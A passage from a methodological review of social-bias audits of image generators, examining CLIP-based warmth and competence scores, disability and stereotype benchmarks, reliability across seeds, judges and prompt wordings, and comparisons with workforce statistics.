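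This might explain some of the odd results. Men scored as warmer than women in six of the eight models and as less competent in seven, the reverse of the usual stereotype. Blue pictures scored as warmer but less competent than red ones in all eight. Choi and colleagues say the typical words in the descriptions support the gender result for competence. But those words were "distinguished", "responsibility" and "intellectual" for men, and "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty" for women, which most readers would take as evidence that the men were shown as more competent.

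The researchers also compared their scores with a standard measure of how positive a text is. The correlation was 0.014 for competence and 0.189 for warmth, which they take as a sign that their scores measure something other than positive wording. That seems right, but a very noisy score would also show a correlation close to zero.

Counting words is simpler. The dictionaries that Nicolas and colleagues built for people's free responses list words for high and low warmth and competence, so software can count each kind in a description. This could recover the distinction between representativeness (how often a description mentions warmth) and direction (whether those mentions are favourable). However, a simple count ignores context, so it would treat "not very confident" as a mention of competence. It may also suit warmth better than competence. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), classifiers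 that looked only at which words occurred in text written by language models did nearly 20% better on warmth than on competence.

In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) showed LLaVA, an open vision-language model, pictures that were nearly identical except for the person's race and gender. They asked it for five keywords about "people like the person in this image" and counted the competence words. White men made up 8% of the pictures but received the most competence words 29% of the time. White male engineers received 2.67 times as many competence words as Black male engineers.

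The pictures in each set differed very little, so most of the gap probably came from LLaVA. An auditor who used LLaVA as a judge could attribute that gap to the generator. A model may also refuse to describe some pictures. GPT-4 Vision, an older OpenAI model, refused to give keywords for 23.4% of the pictures of obese men and 21.1% of the pictures of obese women, but for at most 2% of the pictures of old, young or thin people. If it refuses mainly when its answer would be insulting, the remaining descriptions make the portrayal look kinder than it is.

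### Wheelchairs in 17 generators

The largest use of the CLIP score so far is INCLUDE-BENCH, Lichtenberg and colleagues' test of disability stereotypes. They wrote 352 prompts and used each of 17 generators, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, to make 20 pictures per prompt, or 119,680 in total. The simplest prompts were "Photo of a person" and versions that added a word such as "disabled", "mobility impaired", "blind" or "deaf". Others added an age, gender or race, a place such as a museum, or an activity such as reading. Software then cropped each picture to the most prominent person to reduce the influence of the background.

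All 17 generators mostly drew wheelchairs for "disabled" and "mobility impaired". People in the pictures for "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" scored lowest on both warmth and competence, especially when the prompt gave no context. Pictures from prompts that didn't mention disability scored highest on competence, and pictures of blind, deaf and deafblind people scored in between. Showing disabled people doing something raised their competence scores the most.

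In surveys, people usually rate disabled people, like elderly people, as warm but not very competent, so the low competence is expected but the low warmth is not. Many of the pictures also show elderly people. Old white women appeared almost 20 times as often for "mobility impaired" as for prompts without a disability, and "smiling" was one of the most common words in descriptions of one large set of wheelchair pictures. If the score works like human judgement, old, smiling women in wheelchairs should score as warm.

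Lichtenberg and colleagues explain the mismatch by citing research with implicit measures, in which people associate disability with both less warmth and less competence. Their explanation is that people may hide their real views in surveys, while generators reproduce them. This is plausible, since an earlier study of language models found the same pattern. However, surveys on the stereotype content model usually ask how society sees a group, which gives people less reason to hide their own views.

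More importantly, the explanation leaves few results that could have counted against the score. A high warmth score would have matched the surveys, just as the low one matches the implicit measures. Only a high competence score could have been a problem, and even that might have passed for the "inspiring hero" portrayal of disability that the researchers mention elsewhere. They also expected people with less visible disabilities to look less warm than wheelchair users, as surveys find. The scores showed the opposite, and the researchers again treated this as a discovery about the pictures.

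A prediction made in advance and ratings from people would both have helped. The researchers say the size of the benchmark ruled out annotation by disabled people, but they didn't need ratings for every picture. If the true correlation between human ratings and the score were about 0.5, a random sample of 200 pictures would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60.

Age could also partly explain why the wheelchair pictures score low on competence, since so many of them show old women. Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP's competence scores fall as the faces of White and Black women get older, while the scores for men's faces hardly change. Lichtenberg and colleagues already have age and gender labels for their pictures, so they could compare old women with and without a disability. That comparison would isolate the effect of the disability, but it would also remove part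 of the stereotype, because the generators draw disabled people as old.

### Two scores or one?

Low scores on both dimensions could also mean that both scores measure how pleasant the picture looks. The warm and competent words are all compliments and their opposites are nearly all insults, so the two lines through CLIP's embedding space probably point in partly similar directions. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the two lines. If the picture embeddings were scattered evenly in all directions, the two scores would correlate at ρ, even though the pictures contained no information about either trait. An auditor can calculate ρ from the prompts before generating any pictures.

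The correction that Choi and colleagues use has the opposite effect. For descriptions scattered evenly in all directions, their corrected warmth and competence scores have a correlation of −d. Their formula therefore favours results in which groups are high on one trait and low on the other, while the other formula favours results in which groups are high or low on both. Each study's results match the pattern its formula favours. That is a good reason to try each formula on the other study's data, though it doesn't prove that the results are an artefact.

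A strong smile raises an image's CLIP similarity to both warm and competent words, so one visible feature can easily affect both scores. The effect was largest for Black women, who had the lowest competence scores of any group when they frowned and the highest when they smiled. Attractiveness may affect judge models in a similar way. *Beauty and the Bias* tested seven of them on photographs of 462 people with and without a beauty filter. Attractiveness affected the models' decisions in 86.2% of the scenarios on average. Like people, the models showed a halo effect, meaning they tended to credit attractive faces with other good qualities.

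Some correlation between the warmth and competence scores is reasonable, because faces that look warm to people also tend to look competent, according to evidence reviewed in *The many faces of compensation* (Schmitz, Vanbeneden and Yzerbyt, 2024). When people compare two groups, however, they often see the group that is better on one trait as worse on the other. The researchers tested whether this trade-off affects how people imagine faces. Participants read about two invented groups, then repeatedly chose which of two blurred faces looked more like a member of one of the groups. The average of their choices gave a picture of the face they had in mind. Other people's ratings of these pictures showed a trade-off in warmth, trustworthiness and dominance, but not in competence, which may be harder to see in a face.

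People can judge warmth and competence separately from a face, though. Imhoff, Woelki and colleagues (2013), in *Warmth and competence in your face! Visual encoding of stereotype content*, used the same technique with managers and male nursery teachers. Raters who didn't know which face was which judged the nursery teacher warmer and the manager more competent, and each difference remained after controlling for the other trait.

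An auditor could run the same test on software by generating pictures of managers and male nursery teachers and having people confirm that each group rates higher on one trait. A score that only measures pleasantness would put the same group higher on both, so it could not reproduce that pattern. The auditor could also use the generated faces from *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), which differ in how competent people find them but not reliably in how warm. If a program's warmth score rises with the perceived competence of those faces, the score is probably measuring something more general than warmth.

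The auditor could also use words that don't describe people to build a third line, from unpleasant to pleasant. If the gap in warmth and competence scores between wheelchair users and other people disappears among equally pleasant pictures, the two trait scores add little beyond pleasantness.

### Do people agree with the scores?

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison with human judgement. Wolfe and colleagues used 1,004 artificial faces that at least 30 people had rated on each of 34 attributes, and calculated similar scores with 43 versions of CLIP. For trustworthiness, for example, they subtracted a face's similarity to "untrustworthy" from its similarity to "trustworthy".

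The scores agreed best with people on visible attributes such as gender, age and happiness. They also matched people's ratings much better when the raters agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 between rater agreement and the scores' match with people. This is encouraging in one respect, because no score can match a human consensus that doesn't exist. But only the models trained on the largest dataset, with 2.3 billion pictures, scored trustworthiness much as people do. INCLUDE-BENCH uses an OpenAI version of CLIP, from a family trained on 400 million pictures, so its warmth score may reflect happy expressions much better than trustworthiness.

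Wolfe and colleagues also trained a classifier on the rated faces and applied it to pictures from Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for attractiveness but only 0.65 for "smart", the attribute closest to competence. The lower score could be because the generator doesn't draw smart people distinctively or because the classifier can't recognise them.

Other results are more favourable but less detailed. *Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics* reports that the similarity scores models like CLIP give to pairs of faces and descriptions agree with human ratings of trustworthiness and attractiveness, and that more specific descriptions improve the match. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* covers a study in which, for 58 of 60 pairs of faces, ChatGPT chose the one people had rated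 higher. Each pair matched one of the highest-rated faces of one racial group with one of the lowest-rated of another, so the result is little evidence that ChatGPT can detect the small differences that audits usually look for. According to *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), only a few studies have directly compared human judgements of social traits with those of AI models.

Even a high correlation across faces would not be enough to compare groups. Hausladen and colleagues call CLIP's social judgements human-like, mainly because smiling makes faces seem more positive, but some of its results for age differ from published human ratings. In one human study, White men seemed no warmer as they aged, whereas CLIP gave older men higher warmth scores. An auditor could check for such differences with

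software score = a + b × (human rating) + c × (1 if the person uses a wheelchair, otherwise 0) + error.

If c is below zero, the software gives wheelchair users lower scores than other people whom viewers find equally warm, even if it ranks wheelchair users correctly among themselves. This is the same problem as the unequal starting levels (τ) in questionnaires. None of these studies reports c for disability, so the low warmth scores in INCLUDE-BENCH could come from the generators, from CLIP or from both.

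### How alike a group's members look

Stereotypes also make members of a group seem interchangeable, an effect psychologists call perceived group homogeneity. It appeals to auditors because software can measure how similar pictures are without judging anyone's character.

INCLUDE-BENCH uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains. The software puts the similarities between all n pictures in a table, divides them by n and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is

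exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score equals 1 if all n pictures are identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two pictures with a similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15 and the score is about 1.5.

Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted their pictures into ten clusters by appearance. The two clusters dominated by wheelchairs had the lowest scores, both 1.96, while the other eight ranged from 2.05 to 2.86. Pictures for "disabled" and "mobility impaired" were also less varied than those made without mentioning a disability. Part of that difference in variety is almost automatic, because the same large object in every picture makes the pictures more alike, however different the people are.

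A wheelchair is at least relevant to the prompt "mobility impaired", but showing one for "disabled" narrows the group considerably, since more American adults have a cognitive disability (13.8%) than a mobility disability (12.2%). However, a generator that follows the prompt has to make the disability visible, and cognitive disabilities are hard to show. The researchers left them out of their own prompts for this reason.

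Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, chose a narrower measure that doesn't depend on CLIP. They made 50 pictures for each of 93 stigmatised identities, such as having psoriasis or being homeless, with three versions of Stable Diffusion. For each picture, they calculated how different its skin tone would look from the average for its prompt. The unit, ΔE, reflects human colour vision, and people can barely distinguish skin tones that differ by less than 5. These are the average differences:

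| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| Disabilities | 7.97 | 7.73 | 4.09 |
| "A person", no stigma mentioned | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the generators make stigmatised people look more alike, because 60% to 65% of the pictures of them, depending on the version, differ from the average skin tone by less than pictures of "a person" do on average. But more than half of any set of pictures usually falls below the set's own average difference, because a few unusual pictures raise it. If skin tones followed a normal distribution along a single line from light to dark, this would be true of about 57.5% of the pictures of "a person". The figures for stigmatised people are only slightly higher, and the averages in the table hardly differ. The baseline also comes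 from 50 pictures made with a single prompt, so another neutral wording could easily change the result.

The difference between versions is much clearer. Stable Diffusion XL varies skin tone little more than half as much as its predecessors do, both for stigmatised people and for "a person". An auditor who only compared groups within Stable Diffusion XL would miss most of this loss, because it affects every group.

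## Do the results repeat across images, wordings, judges and models?

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of whether bias scores repeat. It is built from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which pair a stereotypical sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. In one pair, Jerome is very fast and athletic in one sentence, and Tom is in the other. A language model turned this pair into a neutral prompt, "A person sprinting on a track field", a stereotype prompt that replaced "A person" with "A Black person", and an anti-stereotype prompt that used "A White person".

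Dai and colleagues made three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba. Two judge models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each picture showed the stereotype. If the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures get ratings of n, s and a, the scene's lean is

lean = |n − a| − |n − s|.

With ratings of 4, 5 and 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype picture than to its opposite.

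### New seeds

The leans from two single seeds correlate at 0.62. That is somewhat better than the IAT's average retest correlation, but too low to judge a scene from one seed. The formula for averaging repeated IATs, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, works for seeds too. For three seeds it gives

(3 × 0.62) / (1 + 2 × 0.62) = 1.86/2.24 ≈ 0.83,

which is the reliability that Dai and colleagues report. To reach 0.90, an auditor would need

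k = 0.90 × (1 − 0.62) / (0.62 × (1 − 0.90)) ≈ 5.5,

or six seeds in practice.

These figures describe how reliably one can tell scenes apart. The average over the whole test is much steadier because errors in individual scenes mostly cancel out. On the three original seeds, Qwen3-VL's ratings gave a positive lean in 67.7%, 73.4% and 73.6% of scenes. Three seeds may therefore be enough to compare generators across all 1,831 scenes, but not to show that a generator stereotypes movers in particular.

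Measuring how often a yes-or-no attribute appears, such as whether the person shown is a man, takes more pictures per prompt. If the true share of men is p, the standard error of the share measured from n pictures is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 50%, that is 11 percentage points for 20 pictures and 10 points for 25. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which measures how often generators draw what the prompt asks for, justifies using 25 pictures per prompt on the grounds that success rates hardly change after about 15. That stability doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because adding one picture to an average of about 25 can't change it by much.

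### Keeping the prompts that worked

The language model produced 4,705 sets of prompts. Dai and colleagues wanted to study scenes where the generator has a stereotyped default, so they kept only the 1,831 sets whose average lean was positive according to at least one judge. This selection raised Qwen3-VL's average rating of the neutral pictures from 1.62 to 3.39. The main result, that Qwen-Image shows the stereotype in 52% of neutral pictures, therefore applies to scenes chosen for showing stereotypes, as they acknowledge.

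Selection also keeps some scenes that leaned towards the stereotype by chance. To find out how many, the researchers made new pictures of 300 kept and 300 rejected scenes, using three new seeds.

| | Original seeds | Fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept scenes that lean towards the stereotype | 86.6% | 61.2% |
| Rejected scenes that lean towards the stereotype | 0% | 8.7% |
| Average lean, kept scenes | 1.73 | 1.20 |
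| Average lean, rejected scenes | −2.54 | −1.61 |

Weighting the fresh results by the number of scenes in each group gives an estimate for the full set:

(1,831 × 61.2% + 2,874 × 8.7%) / 4,705 ≈ 29%.

Qwen-Image leans towards the stereotype in fewer than a third of the scenes the researchers started with, which is less than half its rate in the scenes they kept.

The gap in average lean between kept and rejected scenes fell from 4.27 to 2.81. With a reliability of 0.83, we would expect it to fall only to about 3.5, so 0.83 may be somewhat too high.

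Most of the stereotyping found during selection was real, though. On Stable Diffusion 3, which played no part in the selection, 50.4% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 17.5% of the rejected ones. An auditor who wants both scenes with strong stereotyping and a rate that selection hasn't inflated can choose the scenes with one set of seeds and score them with another.

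### Flaws in the source sentences

More seeds can't fix an item that doesn't describe a clear stereotype. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) reviewed the source datasets and found that many sentence pairs don't make clear which group or attribute they contrast. Dai and colleagues tried to fix this by having the language model state the contrast before writing any prompts. According to two other judge models, this made the scenes more consistent but the prompts less faithful to the original sentences.

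Some of the confusion remained. One item labelled "gender" asks for wealthy gentlemen going around together in the stereotype prompt and homeless gentlemen doing the same in the opposite prompt. It contrasts wealth, but its result counts towards the generator's gender score. Twelve people reviewed 100 randomly chosen items. They recognised a real stereotype in 75.9% of their judgements, saw none in 7.3% and were unsure about the rest.

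### Two judges and twelve people

For the main results, the judges did not know which attribute was the stereotype. They saw a picture and two descriptions in random order, such as "Black person" and "White person", and chose one or "neither". Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled the neutral pictures as follows:

| | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| Opposite | 5.4% | 3.5% |
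| Neither | 42.0% | 59.6% |

Across all the pictures, the two judges gave the same label 77% of the time and opposite attributes 0.8% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement is about κ = 0.64. They mostly disagreed about whether an attribute was visible enough to count, so the headline rate depends heavily on the judge. The ratio of stereotypes to opposites is about ten to one for both judges.

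Ratings on the 0-to-5 scale vary even more. On a subset of scenes, a third judge, InternVL3, gave Qwen-Image's neutral pictures an average rating of 1.65, while Qwen3-VL gave them 3.22. The two judges ranked four generators in the same order except for two adjacent ones that were swapped, a rank correlation of 0.80. With only four generators, a random order would agree at least that closely one time in six.

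The choice of judge can also determine whether a remedy seems to work. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotyping by shifting the prompt's embedding away from the stereotype. Stereotyping fell according to both judges' ratings, Qwen3-VL's and InternVL3's. But on a combined score that also penalises pictures for ignoring the prompt, the results improved by 13.5 points with Qwen3-VL as the judge and did not change significantly with InternVL3.

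The twelve human raters provide an outside standard. Their average ratings of 300 pictures correlated at 0.76 with Qwen3-VL's and 0.78 with Gemma-4's, but at only 0.46 with InternVL3's. Any two raters correlated at 0.65 on average. From this, one can estimate how well a typical rater would agree with the average of the other eleven:

0.65 × √11 / √(1 + 10 × 0.65) ≈ 0.79.

The two better judges therefore agree with the human raters about as well as another person would. But the 300 pictures include some made from explicit stereotype and anti-stereotype prompts, which are easier to tell apart than two neutral pictures. The correlations also fall to between 0.5 and 0.6 outside race, gender, profession and age. All twelve raters were volunteers from the researchers' own group, so people in general may agree less with each other and with the judges.

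### What a picture can't show

A generator can get a low score because its pictures don't show the attributes the judge is checking for. To test for this, Dai and colleagues measured how often both explicit prompts produced the attribute they asked for, and how often the judges detected neither attribute in the neutral pictures. Each cell gives Qwen3-VL's figure, then GPT-5.4's.

| Type of stereotype | Both requests worked | Neutral picture showed neither |
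|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53% / 44% | 27% / 44% |
| Profession | 41% / 32% | 34% / 56% |
| Race | 35% / 27% | 52% / 67% |
| Religion | 20% / 15% | 55% / 69% |
| Wealth and class | 12% / 5% | 72% / 83% |
| Sexual orientation | 8% / 5% | 91% / 95% |
| Nationality | 7% / 4% | 86% / 93% |
| Disability | 6% / 4% | 87% / 96% |

The researchers treat the last four types as unsuitable for measuring a default. One disability item shows a person, with or without autism, playing with balloons and toy cars at a birthday party. A picture can't show whether the person has autism, so a low rate of stereotypes on this item is not evidence about the generator.

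A request can fail because of a strong stereotype, not only because the attribute is hard to draw. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man every time. Discarding every scene where a request failed would therefore leave out some of the strongest stereotypes.

This resistance is one of the test's most repeatable results. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. The figures were 98% and 52% with new seeds, 97% and 59% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 96% and 38% for Stable Diffusion 3. Part of the gap may come from the items themselves. For example, one item contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one, but anyone studying a chessboard looks fairly smart.

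### Refusals

Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral requests, including 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return one for only 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype rating of the four generators, 3.16, but that average covers only the requests it fulfilled.

Suppose the missing pictures would have had an average rating of r. The full average would then be

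0.788 × 3.16 + 0.212 × r.

This equals Stable Diffusion 3's 3.22 if r is about 3.4, which is quite possible if refusals concentrate on sensitive scenes. It equals GPT Image 2's 3.49 only if r is about 4.7, close to the top of the scale. Refusals could easily explain Nano Banana 2's lead over Stable Diffusion 3, but probably not its lead over GPT Image 2.

Some refusals may also be due to poor prompts. One refused prompt was "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which would be hard for a human to illustrate too.

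### Rewording the prompt

To test how much the scene matters, Dai and colleagues took 300 of the original 4,705 items and wrote two more neutral prompts for each, one asking only for a photo of the subject and the other putting the same subject in a different scene. Among subjects that can be drawn alone, the judge detected one of the two attributes in 33.3% of the original scenes, 24.5% of the plain photos and 19.6% of the new scenes. The direction of the lean also changed often. The mean squared difference between an item's original scene and its plain photo was 0.198, about twice the 0.095 expected if wording made no difference.

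Many of the "neutral" scenes hint at one side of the contrast. For example, the neutral prompt for rich versus poor describes a person counting a few bills at a grocery counter. A language model found such hints in 63% of the original scenes but only 2% of the plain-photo prompts. Hints don't fully explain the leans, which also differed by more than chance in scenes without them.

Wording affects some attributes more than others. Rewording a neutral prompt could change GPT Image 1.5's pictures from mostly women to almost all men, but Balestri found that it barely changed race. Software classified at least 95% of the people from both generators he tested as white, and this pattern was stable across all four prompts, so a single neutral wording would have been enough to detect it.

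Changing how the prompt states gender has less effect. *SCALEX* (2025) compared phrases such as "a doctor who is a woman" and "she is a doctor" by how far each moved the generator's internal representation from the neutral prompt. The pattern of bias across professions was similar for these phrasings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. First names and honorifics such as "Ms." gave less similar patterns, perhaps because names also suggest an age or a culture.

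Small samples can make wording look more important than it is. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used five wordings for each of 20 occupations and made 20 pictures per wording with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. The standard deviation of the share of men across wordings averaged 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest, so they conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing. But a share estimated from 20 pictures has a standard error of up to 11 points, so chance could account for much of this variation, although reusing the same seeds for every wording may have reduced the effect of chance. They also found more variation for occupations associated with women, but those occupations had shares of men closer to 50%, where random variation is greatest.

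Auditors don't always see the full prompt a generator receives. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E drew many more women than men in most of their tests. They noticed that OpenAI was altering their prompts, which may explain the result. Open generators can have hidden text too. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) links demographic bias in generators such as Qwen-Image to the built-in instructions that accompany every prompt. An audit of such a generator measures the combined effect of those instructions and the trained network.

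### Photos, storyboards and comics

Nearly all audits use single photographs. Park, Min and colleagues also asked for storyboards and four-panel comics in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026). Their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each describe two people without saying who did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab, and one of them struggles with the app. The picture counts as biased if the grandfather struggles, counter-biased if the grandson does, and neutral if viewers can't tell.

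The biased share rose from photos to comics in all four commercial generators. For GPT-Image-2 with English prompts, it more than doubled:

| | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 17.7% | 14.5% | 67.7% |
| Storyboard | 29.0% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| Comic | 40.3% | 43.3% | 16.4% |

The data support an increase from photos to comics, but its size is uncertain because each row covers fewer than 70 pictures. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 7 to 38 points.

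Park and colleagues conclude that comics amplify stereotypical interpretations. However, the counter-biased share (100% minus the other two shares) rose even more than the biased share. Among pictures that were either biased or counter-biased, 55% of the photos and 48% of the comics were biased. This percentage also fell from photos to comics for the other three commercial generators, in both languages. A photo can leave open who struggled, but a comic has to show it, so a score that counts only biased pictures will make comics, or any other format that forces a choice, look more biased.

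Comics can still contain stereotypes that these counts miss. The generators showed a truck driver who failed to help at an event as confused or incompetent, but in the story about an optometrist who failed to help, he was too busy. So a counter-biased picture can still include an excuse for the person with the higher status.

The direction of bias differed more clearly between languages, at least in GPT-Image-2's photos. The published percentages correspond to 11 biased and 9 counter-biased photos in English, but 18 biased and 1 counter-biased in Korean. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01), but language may not be the cause, because the Korean prompts also adapt the setting. For example, they move the cab scene from a Walmart to a Korean supermarket.

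The two open generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, had biased shares near zero in every format. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' failure to follow such complicated prompts, so the low shares aren't evidence that these models are fairer.

People assigned these labels, usually one person per picture, and a check on 390 pictures found almost perfect agreement (κ = 0.98). Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested as an automatic judge, labeled only 53% of GPT-Image-2's English photos correctly, while answering "neutral" every time would have been correct for 68%. The judge was more accurate on the comics, so using its labels would have mixed the effect of format with the judge's errors.

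In a small test on 24 videos, the order in which the prompt named two people also changed one model's results. In the truck driver story, Google's Veo 3.1 made the driver the incompetent one in all four videos. With Sora 2, the result flipped both times the researchers swapped the order. Sora may have matched the people to the roles in the order they appeared, which would look like a stereotype in any audit that used only one order.

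### New versions of a generator

Companies replace generators often, and a score for one version may not apply to the next. Gupta and Brown labelled gender with software in 2,000 pictures from each version of Stable Diffusion:

| Version | Men | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points |

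Version 3 Medium is clearly the least skewed by the overall share of men, but it is no better than version 1.5 by the average distance from an even split for each occupation. The two measures give different results because the share of men fell in some occupations and rose in others. Among teachers, it fell from about 80% in the earlier versions to 45%, while among pilots it rose from between 80% and 88% to 98%.

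Stable Diffusion XL does worst on both measures. Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 × 512 pixels, which might have affected XL's pictures because its developers designed it for 1,024 × 1,024. But *SCALEX*, using a different method, also found more gender bias in XL than in version 1.5.

In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 open generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. They report that general-purpose models became less biased over time, while models adapted to particular art styles showed significant bias. However, their prompts asked for 100 everyday objects, and their measure of bias included adding things nobody requested, such as a tree behind an apple. A generator could therefore improve on this measure without changing how it depicts people.

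## Do the scores predict effects on people, or add to a simple count?

Auditors need to check even a repeatable bias score against something outside the pictures. They mostly choose among three standards: an even split between groups, the groups' real shares of a population or workforce, and no harm to people who see the pictures.

The same pictures can meet one standard and fail another. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) made 100 pictures of software developers with Stable Diffusion XL. Software labelled 2% of them as women, whereas women make up 20.3% of American software developers. The table compares the model's default of 2% with three other possible shares. The last column comes from the researchers' experiments, in which people saw pictures of developers and eleven other occupations and then took an IAT.

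| Women among the developers | Against an even split | Against the workforce | Viewers' implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the default) | 48 points too low | 18 points too low | No significant change |
| 20% | 30 points too low | Matches | Not tested |
| 50% | Matches | 30 points too high | No significant change |
| 100% | 50 points too high | 80 points too high | Lower in some comparisons |

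The default clearly fails the first two standards, but a short experiment did not find the kind of harm it tested for. A company that corrected the default to 50% would meet the first standard but still fail the second.

An even split also depends on how the auditor divides people. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, adapted Stable Diffusion XL to draw six racial groups equally often. They had started with seven categories but merged East Asian and Southeast Asian people into one. Together, these two groups therefore get 1/6 of the pictures (17%), instead of the 2/7 (29%) they would have had with seven equal categories. The researchers point out that their method works with any target, which is useful because the idea of equality doesn't determine the right number of categories.

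Asking users doesn't settle the matter either. Sim and colleagues had 525 people choose a policy for how generators should show women and men at work. The most popular choice was to match real workforce shares (44%), followed by showing equal numbers (32.4%), while 18.3% said it doesn't matter. Only 1.3% wanted generators to exaggerate real differences, as Stable Diffusion XL does with software developers. According to *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), users value inclusive pictures but often find stereotypical details more fitting and easier to recognise.

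### What agreement with workforce figures shows

Workforce statistics are a popular check because they are free and detailed. Luo and colleagues build such a comparison into their score for neutral prompts, which measures the distance from a real-world distribution. Others, including Sun and colleagues with VEAT, calculate a score first and then correlate it with employment data. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches automatically for prompts that produce biased pictures, reports rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.72 with US workforce figures, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method.

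Such correlations are good evidence that a score tracks something demographic, because random noise would not line up with employment statistics. They are no evidence about exaggeration. Suppose four occupations employ 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% women, and a generator draws 5%, 30%, 70% and 95%. The rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the ordinary correlation is 0.995, although the generator exaggerates the imbalance in every occupation. To see the exaggeration, an auditor has to fit a line,

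share in pictures = a + b × share in workforce.

Here b is 1.55, so a 10-point difference between two occupations in the workforce becomes a 15.5-point difference in the pictures. A generator that matched the workforce would have b = 1 and a = 0. This calculation needs percentages for both the workforce and the pictures, so it works with a count but not with an effect size d.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had people label the gender of faces in Google's image results, and scored occupations from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.15 in the pictures and 0.08 in American employment data, equivalent to 57.5% and 54% men. They also scored the occupations in news text, but these scores came from word embeddings and had no natural unit, so they had to be rescaled to fit between −1 and 1. This makes the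 finding that pictures are more gendered than text harder to interpret than the comparison with the workforce, although it held with other ways of rescaling.

Comparing pictures with the actual workforce doesn't show whether they cause harm either. Pictures that accurately reflect a male-dominated profession could still discourage girls from entering it, and pictures that exaggerate the imbalance might have no effect on adults who already think of the profession as male. *MineTheGap*'s other checks have the same limit. Its score rose when the researchers strengthened a setting that makes pictures less varied, and fell when they used a technique that makes them more varied. These results support using the score to measure variety, but not to measure the pictures' effects on people.

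### What pictures do to viewers

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 423 Americans searched Google. People in one group each looked for pictures of 22 occupations and uploaded them, and those in another did the same with news text. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples. Everyone then rated which gender they associate with each occupation, again from −1 to 1. Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from neutral than in either of the other groups, which hardly differed from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

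For this experiment the researchers dropped word embeddings and counted how many uploads showed or described a man or a woman. Across occupations, the gender balance of the uploads correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings. That is high for a simple count, but participants chose the uploads themselves. Someone who thinks of nurses as women will probably upload a picture of a woman, and would have given much the same rating without searching. The difference of 0.06 between randomly assigned groups is a better estimate of the pictures' effect, and it is small given that the pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the text.

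Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, prompted Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager. 85% of the pictures showed White men, although men of all races make up only 44.3% of American financial managers. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly looked at six photographed faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw a series of the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, before repeating the task.

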